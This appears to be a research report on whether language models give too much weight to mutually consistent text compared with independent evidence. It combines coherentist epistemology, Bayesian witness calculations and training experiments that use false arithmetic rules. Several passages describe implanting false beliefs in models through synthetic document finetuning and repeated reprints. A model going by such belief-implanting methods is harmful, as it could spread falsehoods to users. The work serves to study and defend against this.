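# Internal coherence versus external support in how language models form beliefs

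## The question and the terms it needs

A body of text can be consistent in every detail and still be false. Its internal coherence is how far its claims are consistent with and support one another. Its external support is evidence for those claims from outside the text, such as an independent observation. Historians and courts have long distinguished the two. The distinction also matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn mostly from text. A crank literature, an invented legal system or a ring of papers that cite one another reaches them as fluent, consistent prose. The question is whether they give such text more weight than it deserves.

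Suppose a hundred web pages, including a chronicle, a biography of the mayor and a study of the rebuilding, describe a fire that burned down a small town's market in 1742. Their dates match and they cite each other, but they all go back to one enthusiast who never saw a record of any fire. Four other documents mention a flood in the same town in 1751: a burial register, a miller's accounts, a mason's bill and a letter from a passing merchant. The four writers did not know of each other, and two of them disagree about the day. A historian would believe in the flood and doubt the fire, because the four writers were in a position to know about the flood, while the enthusiast had no evidence of a fire. A language model trained on all 104 texts is not told where they came from.

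### How a language model learns from text

A language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. In pretraining, developers run the model on a very large corpus (collection of texts), and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make each token that came next in the text slightly more probable. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the statements in the corpus have no "true" or "false" labels. The corpus provides only examples of fluent language, and the model has to approximate their overall distribution.

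Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented every stage of training for a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering, and the one after it used 50 or 100 billion tokens for practice with long documents. The models then went through finetuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all training after the base model at 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of the pretraining text.

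Text can also reach a finished model through retrieval, in which software fetches documents when a question is asked and places them in the model's input, the prompt, without changing the model itself. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts into the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with one, it almost always named the prompt as its source. They compared it with models that had undergone synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which is finetuning on many machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. Those models used the claim as their own knowledge and held on to it more often when a user pushed back. Evidence about retrieved text therefore does not carry over directly to training text, or vice versa.

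Either way, the contact with the world is second-hand. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) treats each sentence in a corpus as a sample from a distribution that depends on the experiences of the society that wrote it. On this view, a model can learn about floods because people who lived through floods wrote about them. Krestnikov (2026) writes in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that "models compress text, not reality." But a program can check a proof or run code during training, and a deployed model can use tools whose results do not depend on what anyone has written. Such checks are far easier to apply to mathematics and software than to a claim about a market fire in 1742.

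*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of how a model could learn to distinguish true from false by predicting text without truth labels, which is that false statements tend to occur together. In a set of annotated news articles, about 2 percent of the event mentions with a definite label were false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one false statement can therefore predict the next statement better. The researchers trained a very small network on artificial text with this property, and it learned to separate true from false. In that text, however, the "true" attribute of a subject is the frequent one, and the false ones are random, so a false claim repeated more often than the fact would count as true. The result therefore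 doesn't establish that a model can detect errors that agree with each other.

### What "belief" means for a model

Applying the word "belief" to language models is contested. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) denied that a simple question-answering system, properly speaking, has beliefs, since it does not inhabit the world its users share. Shanahan's follow-up, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), kept the warning but added that less caution is needed as such systems gain capabilities. This report defines belief operationally and makes no claim about consciousness. A model believes a claim to the extent that it asserts the claim, uses it in other tasks, defends it when challenged and represents it the way it represents known truths. Sutradhar and Roger use much the same idea, that a model believes a fact when it "behaves as if it does".

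Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the word "belief" helps predict what models do. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a party game, and which condition of a social science experiment will score higher. They asked about each case in 16 ways, sometimes for a probability and sometimes for a decision or a bet at stated odds. They used some of the answers to infer a degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. So "belief" is a useful description of strong models, at least in yes-or-no problems like these, and a looser one for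 the small models that many experiments use.

Researchers measure belief in four ways, and the results do not always agree.

The simplest way to test whether a model believes a claim is to ask it, but the answer depends a good deal on the form of the question. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models short news reports containing false claims about invented people. After a single report, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64 percent of the claims when it had to answer True or False, but 11 percent when it could also answer Unsure.

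Probabilities are a finer-grained measure of belief. An experimenter can read the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, or ask the model to state a probability. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities measure the underlying belief relatively well, especially in capable models.

A model may recite a claim, or play along with it, without relying on it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore test whether a model uses a claim in other tasks and whether it holds to the claim when challenged. They train a model on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, ask it to write code for a smart oven, and have a second model try to argue it out of the claim. They call the combined result belief depth.

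The last measure is a truth probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations rather than its answers. It distinguishes statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions for calling such an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence here is a property of the model's representations, not of a corpus.

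### What it would mean to overweight coherence

Agreement can be excellent evidence when it comes from independent sources. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* treats sources as independent if the chance that a source gives a particular report depends only on whether the claim it reports on is true, and not on the other claims or the other reports. If several such sources, each somewhat more reliable than a coin toss, give matching reports, the match is hard to explain unless the reports are true. Coherentists, philosophers who hold that beliefs gain justification by fitting together, draw on this fact. Agreement is weaker evidence the more the sources share an origin.

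How much force it loses is a matter of arithmetic. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors of equal size. If *k* sources have errors with correlation *ρ*, together they are worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent sources. With *ρ* at 0.5, a hundred texts are worth 1.98, and no number of further texts will ever bring the total above 2. With *ρ* at 1 they are worth one.

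For true-or-false claims, Shao and colleagues calculated the exact value of three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65 percent of the time. The last column below converts their figures into the belief a reader should end with after starting at 50 percent.

| Correlation between the reports' correctness | Worth in independent reports | Warranted belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
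| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

Overweighting coherence can be defined by comparing two corpora that repeat a claim equally often, in the same formats, and with sources of the same apparent quality. The model must also have found the claim equally likely before seeing either corpus. The texts in one corpus explain, cite and presuppose each other, while those in the other do not. The model overweights coherence if the more coherent corpus raises its belief in the claim by more than the independence of that corpus's sources warrants. If a single author wrote both corpora, the mutual support adds no independent source, so a larger increase in belief from the coherent corpus needs some other justification.

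Consistency removes one reason for doubt, even when every claim comes from the same author, because claims that contradict each other cannot all be true. A fair comparison corpus should therefore contain unconnected claims that do not contradict each other; otherwise the experiment measures how models handle contradiction. Krestnikov ran a test close to the ideal one, training small models from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Frequency and format stay fixed, and only the structure of the errors varies.

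Discounting agreement too heavily is also a mistake. Shao and colleagues instructed models to count each source only once, in a setting where reports from the same source erred independently. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers moved away from the correct probabilities. The added error was almost exactly what the rule itself would produce, which implies that their answers without the instruction had been close to correct.

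The prompts in that experiment stated how the reports depended on each other, which real text seldom does. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 news articles and linked 18.9 percent of them to a near-copy at another outlet. When they had language models reword 200 articles, the same detector caught none of the rewrites. If one author wrote the same story as a chronicle, a biography and a scholarly study, the common source would be at least as hard to detect. For most real corpora, then, one can say which way the warranted belief should move, but not how far.

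### Rival explanations

If a model came to believe in the market fire, coherence would be only one possible explanation. The model might also believe it because there are twenty-five times as many pages about the fire as about the flood, and some of the fire pages look like scholarship. Fires were also common in eighteenth-century towns, and nobody has written a page denying that the market burned.

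Frequency is the hardest of these to remove, because a text that supports a claim usually also repeats it. Metales and colleagues found that replacing one report with three identical reprints raised acceptance of lies about invented people from 6 to 71 percent in Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, and from 21 to 90 percent in Microsoft's phi4. But the number of reprints alone does not explain their results. With ten reprints, acceptance fell to 44 and 50 percent respectively, and when all three reprints came from a single outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies. Frequency also imperfectly predicts what a model learns in pretraining. At some points in its training, the model in *LMEnt* (2025) forgot about 5 percent of the facts that had just appeared more than a thousand times, and learned 8 percent of those that had appeared ten times or fewer.

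Source cues are the marks of authority on a text, such as a named expert, a journal or a well-known outlet. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a false claim in the prompt swayed models far more often when it came with an apparently credible outside source than when the user merely believed it. Models do not necessarily rely on the right cues. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5, for a figure and then told them that a named news site gave a different one. The site's popularity influenced the models about twice as much as its reliability did, but both effects were small.

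A model can also recognise a cue without acting on it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) set two conflicting sources against each other and then swapped their track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5 percent of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol reversed its choices completely. But when the experimenters varied whether reports rested on independent evidence, GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by less than one percentage point, against 70 points for the older GPT-5.4. Progress on one cue evidently does not ensure progress on the other. Source cues may matter less in training. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their synthetic documents to feature real, fictional or no recognisable people and institutions, and the changes made no difference to what the model came to believe.

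Prior plausibility mattered much more in the same experiments. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each of 24 false claims before being trained on them. On most of their measures, this probability accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in how well training instilled the claims. A coherent corpus about a plausible claim will do well regardless of how much its coherence contributes.

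The remaining factor is a lack of competing text. When few reliable texts exist on a subject, whatever anyone has written dominates. This gap is called a data void. Metales and colleagues found that after three reprints, phi4 accepted 90 percent of lies about invented people, but only 24 percent of lies that contradicted facts it had already learned. It accepted true statements about the invented people at nearly the same rate as the lies, since it had nothing to check either against.

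## Agreeing witnesses: when coherence is evidence of truth

A historian who doubts the market fire of 1742 applies the rule that agreement between accounts is weak evidence if they all go back to one person. Philosophers have argued for decades over why this is so, and over whether coherence can justify a belief without external support.

### Coherentism and two objections to it

The argument starts from a regress. If Lucy believes that she will pass tomorrow's exam, she presumably has reasons, such as her belief that she prepared well. That belief needs reasons of its own, and so do those reasons. Foundationalists end the regress with beliefs that do not depend on other beliefs for support. Descartes wanted these to be self-evident, but little of what people think they know follows from self-evident truths. Other foundationalists require only that experience, or something else that isn't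 a belief, give these beliefs some support, which later evidence may overturn.

Coherentists reject this picture. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains, Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and to a single belief only as part of that system. The system's coherence justifies it, so no chain of reasons has to end anywhere. This is a theory of justification, not truth. Most modern coherentists either accept that a belief is true if it corresponds to the facts or take the notion of truth for granted.

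However, coherence is a relation among beliefs, and it is unclear why it should indicate anything about the world outside them. Philosophers call this the isolation objection. The alternative systems objection adds that for every coherent system, one can conceive of an equally coherent one that contradicts it. For example, a detailed history of a town in which the market burned down and an equally detailed history in which it never did can both be coherent. Methods that search for truth by looking for a consistent set of answers have the same problem.

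Most influential coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. BonJour gave this role to "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, roughly those that a person acquires without inferring them from other beliefs. This response brings coherentism close to weak foundationalism, the view that coherence can add credibility only to beliefs that already have some.

### What coherence is

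A. C. Ewing proposed in 1934 that a set of beliefs is coherent if it is consistent and each belief follows logically from the others taken together. Hardly any everyday set of beliefs meets this standard. Suppose that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and that he deposited a large sum of money the next day. These three statements fit together well, but none follows from the other two.

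In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis defined coherence using probability instead of logic. On his definition, a set of statements is coherent if each is more probable given all the others than it is without them. The statements about John qualify. In *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Olsson (2002) describes a set that also qualifies but should not. In a certain town, all students and nobody else like parties, all people in their eighties and nobody else watch birds, and very few people are both students and in their eighties. Four statements about a murder suspect are that he is a student, likes parties, is in his eighties and watches birds. Each statement is certain given one of the others, but the first two together make the last two very unlikely.

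On BonJour's definition, a coherent system must be logically consistent. Its coherence increases with its probabilistic consistency and with the number and strength of the inferences that connect its beliefs, and decreases if it splits into unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies. The penalty for unconnected parts handles the case of the elderly student, but BonJour said little about how to weigh the criteria against each other. Counting connections also favors larger systems, because they have room for more connections.

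Later philosophers tried to measure coherence with a single number. One measure, overlap, divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all are true by the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose two witnesses both say that Steve did it, and two others both say that Steve, Martin or David did it. Overlap gives both pairs the maximum score of 1, because the witnesses in each pair agree completely. Shogenji's measure gives the first pair a higher score, because they agree on something more specific. Olsson uses the same kind of example to distinguish how well reports agree from how striking their agreement is.

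### Ten suspects

Lewis defended the value of agreement with an example about unreliable witnesses. A single report may add little to the probability of an initially unlikely story. But if several witnesses independently tell the same story, it becomes highly probable, because there are a great many false stories each could have told and they would be unlikely to choose the same one.

A small calculation shows how this works, using a model that Olsson's *The Impossibility of Coherence* (2005) adapted from earlier work with the same purpose. The police have ten equally likely suspects, exactly one of whom is guilty. Each witness has a 0.2 probability of being reliable. A reliable witness names the guilty person, and any other witness names one of the ten at random.

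Suppose the first witness names Jones. If Jones is guilty, the probability of this report is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, because the witness may be reliable or may guess Jones by luck. If Jones is innocent, the witness can name him only by a random guess, and the probability is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The report is therefore 3.5 times as likely if Jones is guilty. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given evidence, the report multiplies the odds of his guilt by 3.5, from 1:9 to 3.5:9, which is a probability of 28 percent. A second independent witness who names Jones multiplies the odds by 3.5 again, to 12.25:9, or about 58 percent. A third raises them to about 42.9:9, or 83 percent.

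| Witnesses who name Jones | All independent | Later witnesses copy the first | No witness is ever reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | 58% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 83% | 28% | 10% |

A witness who copies the first will name Jones whether or not Jones is guilty, so his report leaves the odds of guilt unchanged. The same is true of each additional paper in a ring of papers that only repeat one another. Lewis remarked that if such agreement did count as evidence, liars who "got together and fudged their stories into agreement" would be serving the truth. If no witness is ever reliable, each names Jones with probability 0.1 whether or not Jones is guilty, so their reports don't change the odds either.

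Agreement between witnesses is evidence of truth because independent errors usually differ. Two reliable witnesses always agree, since only one person is guilty, while two who guess at random among ten suspects name the same one only one time in ten. With a hundred suspects, they would do so one time in a hundred, and two agreeing witnesses would then raise the probability of Jones's guilt from 1 percent to 87 percent. This inference fails if one witness copies the other, because they then make the same errors.

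Witnesses can also make the same error without communicating. Suppose every witness who has to guess names Jones because he has a criminal record. In the case with ten suspects, three witnesses naming Jones would then raise the probability of his guilt only from 10 to 18 percent.

The reports of independent witnesses are still correlated. Once the first witness has named Jones, the chance that the second will name him rises from 10 to 13.6 percent, because Jones is now more likely to be guilty. Once it is settled whether Jones did it, the first report no longer affects that chance. Olsson defends this condition, called conditional independence, as the right one for questions about coherence and truth.

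### Can agreement create credibility from nothing?

Lewis held that each report must have some credibility of its own. BonJour disagreed, and thought Lewis's example showed that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation.

The witnesses who are never reliable are a counterexample. Michael Huemer gave a general proof in 1997 for witnesses who say the same thing, and Olsson extended it to witnesses who make different statements. Huemer's case is simpler and can be proved in a few lines. Let *A* be the claim, and let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be two reports of it.

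1. Each report is worthless alone: *P*(*A* | *E*₁) = *P*(*A*), and likewise for *E*₂.
2. It follows that each report is equally probable whether *A* is true or false: *P*(*E*₁ | *A*) = *P*(*E*₁ | not-*A*), and likewise for *E*₂.
3. By conditional independence, the probability of getting both reports is the product of their separate probabilities, both when *A* is true and when it is false. The pair is therefore also equally probable in either case.
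4. By Bayes's theorem, *P*(*A* | *E*₁, *E*₂) = *P*(*A*).

A hundred independent witnesses who all named Jones would convince almost anyone, because hardly anyone is certain beforehand that witnesses only guess. Even a slight initial chance that they know something can grow as more of them agree. This may make BonJour's claim seem right despite the proof, which an archived 2012 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry called "a probabilistic vindication of the traditional isolation objection".

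Several philosophers have tried to defend BonJour by rejecting one of the premises. William Roche suggested in 2010 that BonJour used "a report without credibility" to mean one that leaves the claim at a probability of 50 percent, not one that leaves its probability unchanged. When reports like that agree, they can together raise the probability further. But a report that raised the probability of Jones's guilt from 10 to 50 percent would be good evidence, so on this reading BonJour and Lewis have little left to disagree about.

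Another way out is to require less independence. Lewis himself required only that the reports be independent if the claim is false. Suppose that two witnesses each name Jones a tenth of the time, whether or not he is guilty. If he is innocent, they do so independently; if he is guilty, they always do so on the same occasions. One report alone is no evidence of his guilt. The probability that both name him, however, is 10 percent if he is guilty and 1 percent if he is innocent, so their agreement raises the probability of his guilt to 53 percent. This agreement seems to produce credibility from nothing, but how often the reports coincide depends on whether Jones is guilty. The pair therefore has a connection to the truth that neither witness has alone, and few people would call such witnesses independent.

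Huemer came to think his own proof was a mistake and proposed weaker versions of both premises. These weaker premises are consistent with BonJour's position, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Huemer did not show that they imply it. Ted Poston argued in 2021 that the result depends on the framework of probability theory and does not carry over to Paul Thagard's theory, in which claims cohere by explaining one another. But Thagard's theory gives reports of observation some acceptability of their own, so it also relies on more than coherence. BonJour gradually moved away from his original coherentism.

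### The impossibility results

Philosophers call a measure of coherence truth-conducive if sets of reports that score higher on it are more likely to be true, other things being equal. Two theorems from the early 2000s imply that no measure is truth-conducive, at least if it must tell certain sets of reports apart. This holds even if Lewis was right and the sources are independent and somewhat credible.

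Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show that four plausible assumptions contradict each other:

- Coherence applies to sets of statements of any size.
- It depends only on the probabilities of the statements and their combinations.
- Of any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other.
- The more coherent a set is, the more credible it is, other things being equal.

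Their sources are independent and equally reliable. Reliability is 1 minus a ratio, which is the chance that a source reports a statement if it is false divided by the chance that it reports the statement if it is true. A useless source therefore has a reliability of 0 and a perfect one has a reliability of 1. The proof compares two sets of three statements. The middle columns below give the probabilities before any source has reported. The last two give the probability that all three statements are true after three sources have reported them.

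| Set | All true | One false | Two false | All false | Credibility at reliability 0.5 | Credibility at reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 17% | 61% |
| B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 15% | 65% |

B is more credible when the sources are good, and A is more credible when they are poor. Good sources seldom make two mistakes at once, so credibility depends mostly on the chance that exactly one statement is false, which is lower for B. Poor sources make two mistakes fairly often, so the 70 percent chance of two false statements makes B less credible. Coherence is assumed not to depend on the sources, so whichever set one calls more coherent is less credible at some level of reliability. Bovens and Hartmann would give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

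Olsson obtained a similar result from a simpler case, in which two independent witnesses say the same thing. He holds fixed the initial probability that a witness is reliable and varies the initial probability of the claim, which in the example means changing the number of suspects. If each witness is reliable with probability 0.05, the suspect they both name has a 29 percent probability of being guilty when there are five suspects and 21 percent when there are ten. If each is reliable with probability 0.5, the probability is instead higher with ten suspects, at 93 percent, than with five, at 90 percent. A longer list makes each suspect less likely to be guilty at the outset, but it also makes the witnesses less likely to agree by chance, and which effect is larger depends on how reliable they are.

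Shogenji's measure counts agreement on one of ten suspects as more coherent than agreement on one of five, so it gives the wrong order when reliability is 0.05. A measure with the opposite ranking gives the wrong order at 0.5. Olsson proves that every measure that assigns different scores to different cases of full agreement gives the wrong order at some level of reliability. The theorem doesn't apply to overlap, which gives all these cases a score of 1, but Olsson had already found another problem with it. Suppose two people who watched a die both say that it showed a one. Of a hundred people who watched another throw, 99 say it showed a one, and the last says it showed a one or a two. Only the first group's reports overlap perfectly, but the second group's reports are better evidence.

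### Replies to the impossibility results

In *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, Meijs and Douven (2006) suggest five ways to avoid the impossibility result. The simplest is to count two sets as equally coherent whenever the reliability of the sources determines which set is more probable. The more coherent of two sets would then always be the more probable one. Olsson objects that a measure which scores all cases of full agreement alike doesn't help in judging agreeing witnesses, which courts and ordinary people often have to do.

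Another suggestion is to change what "other things being equal" covers. Bovens and Hartmann compare sets whose statements are equally likely to all be true together. Meijs and Douven would instead compare sets whose individual statements are equally probable. They knew of no counterexample to truth-conduciveness under this condition, but had no proof that none exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding more and more things fixed may end up making coherence truth-conducive by definition.

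Their remaining proposals are to define reliability differently, to apply coherence to statements that nobody has reported, and to use judgements of coherence to help set the initial probabilities. Meijs and Douven also describe a case that counts against coherence under Bovens and Hartmann's assumptions. "This bird is black", "this bird is a crow" and "this bird has a lifelong mate" clearly cohere better than "this chair is brown", "electrons are negatively charged" and "today is Thursday". The probabilities can be chosen so that both sets are equally likely at the start, yet the unrelated statements end up more probable at some levels of reliability.

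Other philosophers accept the theorems and look for a weaker link between coherence and truth. Roche showed in 2013 that assuming a set is coherent raises the probability of each of its members, though perhaps only a little. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable, on almost all established measures of coherence. This would make coherence a fallible sign of truth, much like other evidence.

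The theorems show that there is no general rule for comparing the credibility of two bodies of testimony by their coherence alone. The comparison also requires knowing something about the sources. This is consistent with the calculation about the ten suspects, in which a second independent witness raises the probability of guilt from 28 to 58 percent.

### Coherence as a sign of reliable sources

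Olsson and Stefan Schubert proposed in 2007 that greater coherence, on some measures, makes it more likely that the sources are reliable, at least in a standard case.

With ten suspects, a single report provides no evidence about whether the witness is reliable, so the probability that he is stays at 20 percent. If a second independent witness names the same suspect, the probability rises to 41 percent for each of them, and after a third to 59 percent. Agreement is more striking, and raises this probability more, when there are more suspects. With two agreeing witnesses, the probability that each is reliable is 23 percent if there are two suspects, 41 percent if there are ten and 84 percent if there are a hundred. The probability that the named suspect is guilty does not rise steadily with the number of suspects. It is 69 percent with two suspects, 58 percent with ten and 87 percent with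 a hundred.

In this case, Shogenji's measure, which gives higher scores to more specific agreement, is a better guide to whether the witnesses are reliable than to whether their testimony is true. But Schubert proved in 2012 that no measure of coherence indicates reliability in general. Like the inference to guilt, the inference to reliability also requires the witnesses to be independent. If the second witness copies the first, the probability that the first is reliable stays at 20 percent.

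### How much credibility and independence agreement needs

Agreement among enough independent sources can make a claim probable even when each source has very low credibility. If six independent witnesses are each reliable one time in twenty and all name Jones, his guilt is about 58 percent probable. Two independent witnesses who are each reliable one time in five would give about the same probability. Olsson points out that if witnesses were fully reliable, their agreement would add nothing, because one report would settle the matter.

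Witnesses can also be only partly independent, and even a small chance of copying makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose the second witness copies the first with probability 0.1 and otherwise reports independently. Two matching reports then make Jones's guilt 44 percent probable instead of 58 percent, which removes nearly half of what the second witness would have added. If he copies half the time, the probability is 32 percent, barely above the 28 percent from one witness alone.

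Agreement is therefore evidence of truth when each source has some tendency to get the facts right and the sources can err independently. The documents about the flood of 1751 meet both conditions, and the pages about the market fire meet neither.

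## Two systems of arithmetic in one training corpus

If every true system can have an equally coherent false counterpart, a learner that relies on coherence alone cannot choose between them. Krestnikov created small versions of this situation by building corpora that contain both correct and wrong solutions to problems. In some corpora the wrong solutions contain random errors, and in others they all follow one consistent false rule. If consistency helps a false claim, a model should learn the false rule more readily than the random errors.

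### The problems and the errors

The problems cover multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each main corpus has 5,000 of them, and a computer algebra program verifies the solutions. One problem is to expand and simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*.

- The correct solution expands the bracket to 6*x* + 15 and arrives at 2*x* + 15.
- A solution with a random error might expand the bracket correctly but then arrive at 2*x* + 11.
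- A solution that follows the false rule multiplies only the first term in the bracket. It expands the bracket to 6*x* + 5 and arrives at 2*x* + 5.

Anyone who has worked out the false rule can predict the wrong answer to every problem of its type, whereas the random error in one problem doesn't help predict the error in the next.

The models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current chatbots. The main experiments use four sizes, from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Even the largest is smaller than the smallest version of OpenAI's old GPT-2. The models were trained from scratch on these corpora, and nothing in the text marks a solution as right or as coming from a good source. Prior plausibility and source cues therefore cannot explain a preference for either kind of solution.

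### Prediction as compression

Krestnikov expected consistency to matter because predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same task. A technique called arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to store text in fewer bits. If the model gave the next token a probability *p*, storing that token takes about −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out that standard training minimises the total number of bits needed to store the training text this way.

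*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) counts both the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to describe the text once one has the model. A general rule saves space because it has to be stored only once. Suppose that each of the 5,000 problems contains one of eight equally likely errors, chosen at random. Recording which error occurred takes three bits per problem, or 15,000 bits. A consistent false rule takes a fixed number of bits however many problems there are, and so does the true rule. If one of two false rules is chosen at random for each problem, recording the choices takes one bit per problem, or 5,000 bits.

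Krestnikov informally predicted that an idealized learner looking for the shortest description would favor the truth over random errors, but would have no reason to favor it over a single false rule of about the same length. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that the known links between prediction and compression do not yet provide guarantees for actual large language models.

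The argument also has a gap, since a language model has to predict the whole corpus, including the wrong solutions, rather than choose one of two theories. If half the solutions to problems of a certain kind are correct, the model needs the fewest bits on average to store the solution to a new one when it gives the correct solution a probability of one half. This is true whether the errors are random or consistent. A perfect compressor would reproduce the frequencies in either corpus. Any preference for truth beyond that has to come from the model's imperfections, for instance because it learns a regular pattern sooner or better than scattered exceptions.

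### Two ways to measure a preference

Earlier versions of Krestnikov's paper compared solutions in pairs. The model receives a new problem with one correct and one wrong solution, and the experimenter checks which one it assigns a higher probability. Pair accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the correct solution wins. When the errors are random, 50 percent is the wrong baseline for a model with no preference.

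Suppose a problem has one correct answer and four possible false ones. In the training data, half of the solutions to such problems are correct, and the other half are split equally among the four errors. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each false answer 0.125. The correct answer is then four times as probable as any single false one, so it ranks higher in every paired comparison. Pair accuracy is 100 percent, although the model favors correct answers no more than their frequency warrants.

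The current version of the paper, from November 2026, instead adds up the probabilities of all the false answers that the error generator could have produced. The summed share of the truth is

*P*(true) / [*P*(true) + sum of *P*(each false answer)].

In the example this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 50 percent. A score above 50 percent means the model favors the truth more than its frequency in training would justify. When the errors follow one rule, each problem has only one false answer, so 50 percent is the neutral score on both measures.

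The difference undermined the result that had seemed most revealing. Krestnikov had trained the smallest model on corpora with between one and ten false rules, choosing at random which rule applied to each problem. Pair accuracy jumped when he added a second false rule, and he took this as evidence that the random choice had made the false system harder to compress. The table compares his results with the scores of a model that only copies frequencies.

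| False rules | Copying model's probability for each false answer | Copying model's pair accuracy | Copying model's summed share | Pair accuracy of Krestnikov's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 46.6% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 100% | 50% | 77.6% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 100% | 50% | 82.8% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 100% | 50% | 84.8% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 100% | 50% | 88.3% |

The copying model has no preference for truth, yet its results show the same jump between one rule and two. The further rise in the last column is also unsurprising, because an imprecise model ranks two probabilities wrongly less often when they are far apart.

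Krestnikov withdrew the claims that did not hold up under this kind of control. He now presents the experiments with several rules, and others that varied the description length of the errors, as negative controls rather than evidence for a mechanism. The first results had also seemed to show a preference for truth that grew steadily from 65 percent in the smallest model to 85 percent in the largest. But he says that pair accuracy exaggerates the excess over chance by a factor of three to four, and that the experiments establish a preference at 86 million parameters but not below. An earlier version also reported that pair accuracy was higher in conditions where gzip, an ordinary file compressor, compressed the wrong solutions less well than the correct ones. Since most of those conditions had several possible false answers per problem, that correlation can't establish a mechanism either.

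### Random errors

When the errors were random, the models with 86 million parameters assigned correct answers 59.0 percent of the summed probability. Their pair accuracy was 87.4 percent, but most of that apparent preference for the truth came from the false answers splitting their half of the probability among themselves. The nine points above 50 percent are a real departure from copying the frequencies in the training data.

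The smaller models scored far below 50 percent. Krestnikov's figures for the gap between the two measures imply summed shares of roughly 12, 22 and 36 percent, from the smallest model upwards. These low shares don't mean that small models prefer falsehood, because an imprecise model gives a little probability to many wrong answers, and the summed share counts all of it against the single correct one. This biases the measure against the truth, most of all in weak models, and the 59.0 percent may understate the largest model's preference for correct answers.

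The preference persisted when wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with one, two or four randomly wrong solutions for each correct one. He tested them on a broader selection of problems, which gives slightly lower figures, and again on problems whose correct and wrong solutions were about equally long.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Truth's share if the model copied frequencies | Measured share, all test problems | Measured share, solutions of equal length |
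|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

When the training data contained four wrong solutions for every correct one, the models still assigned correct answers well over 20 percent of the probability, more than their share of the data. But most of the probability went to wrong answers, and each condition had only two training runs.

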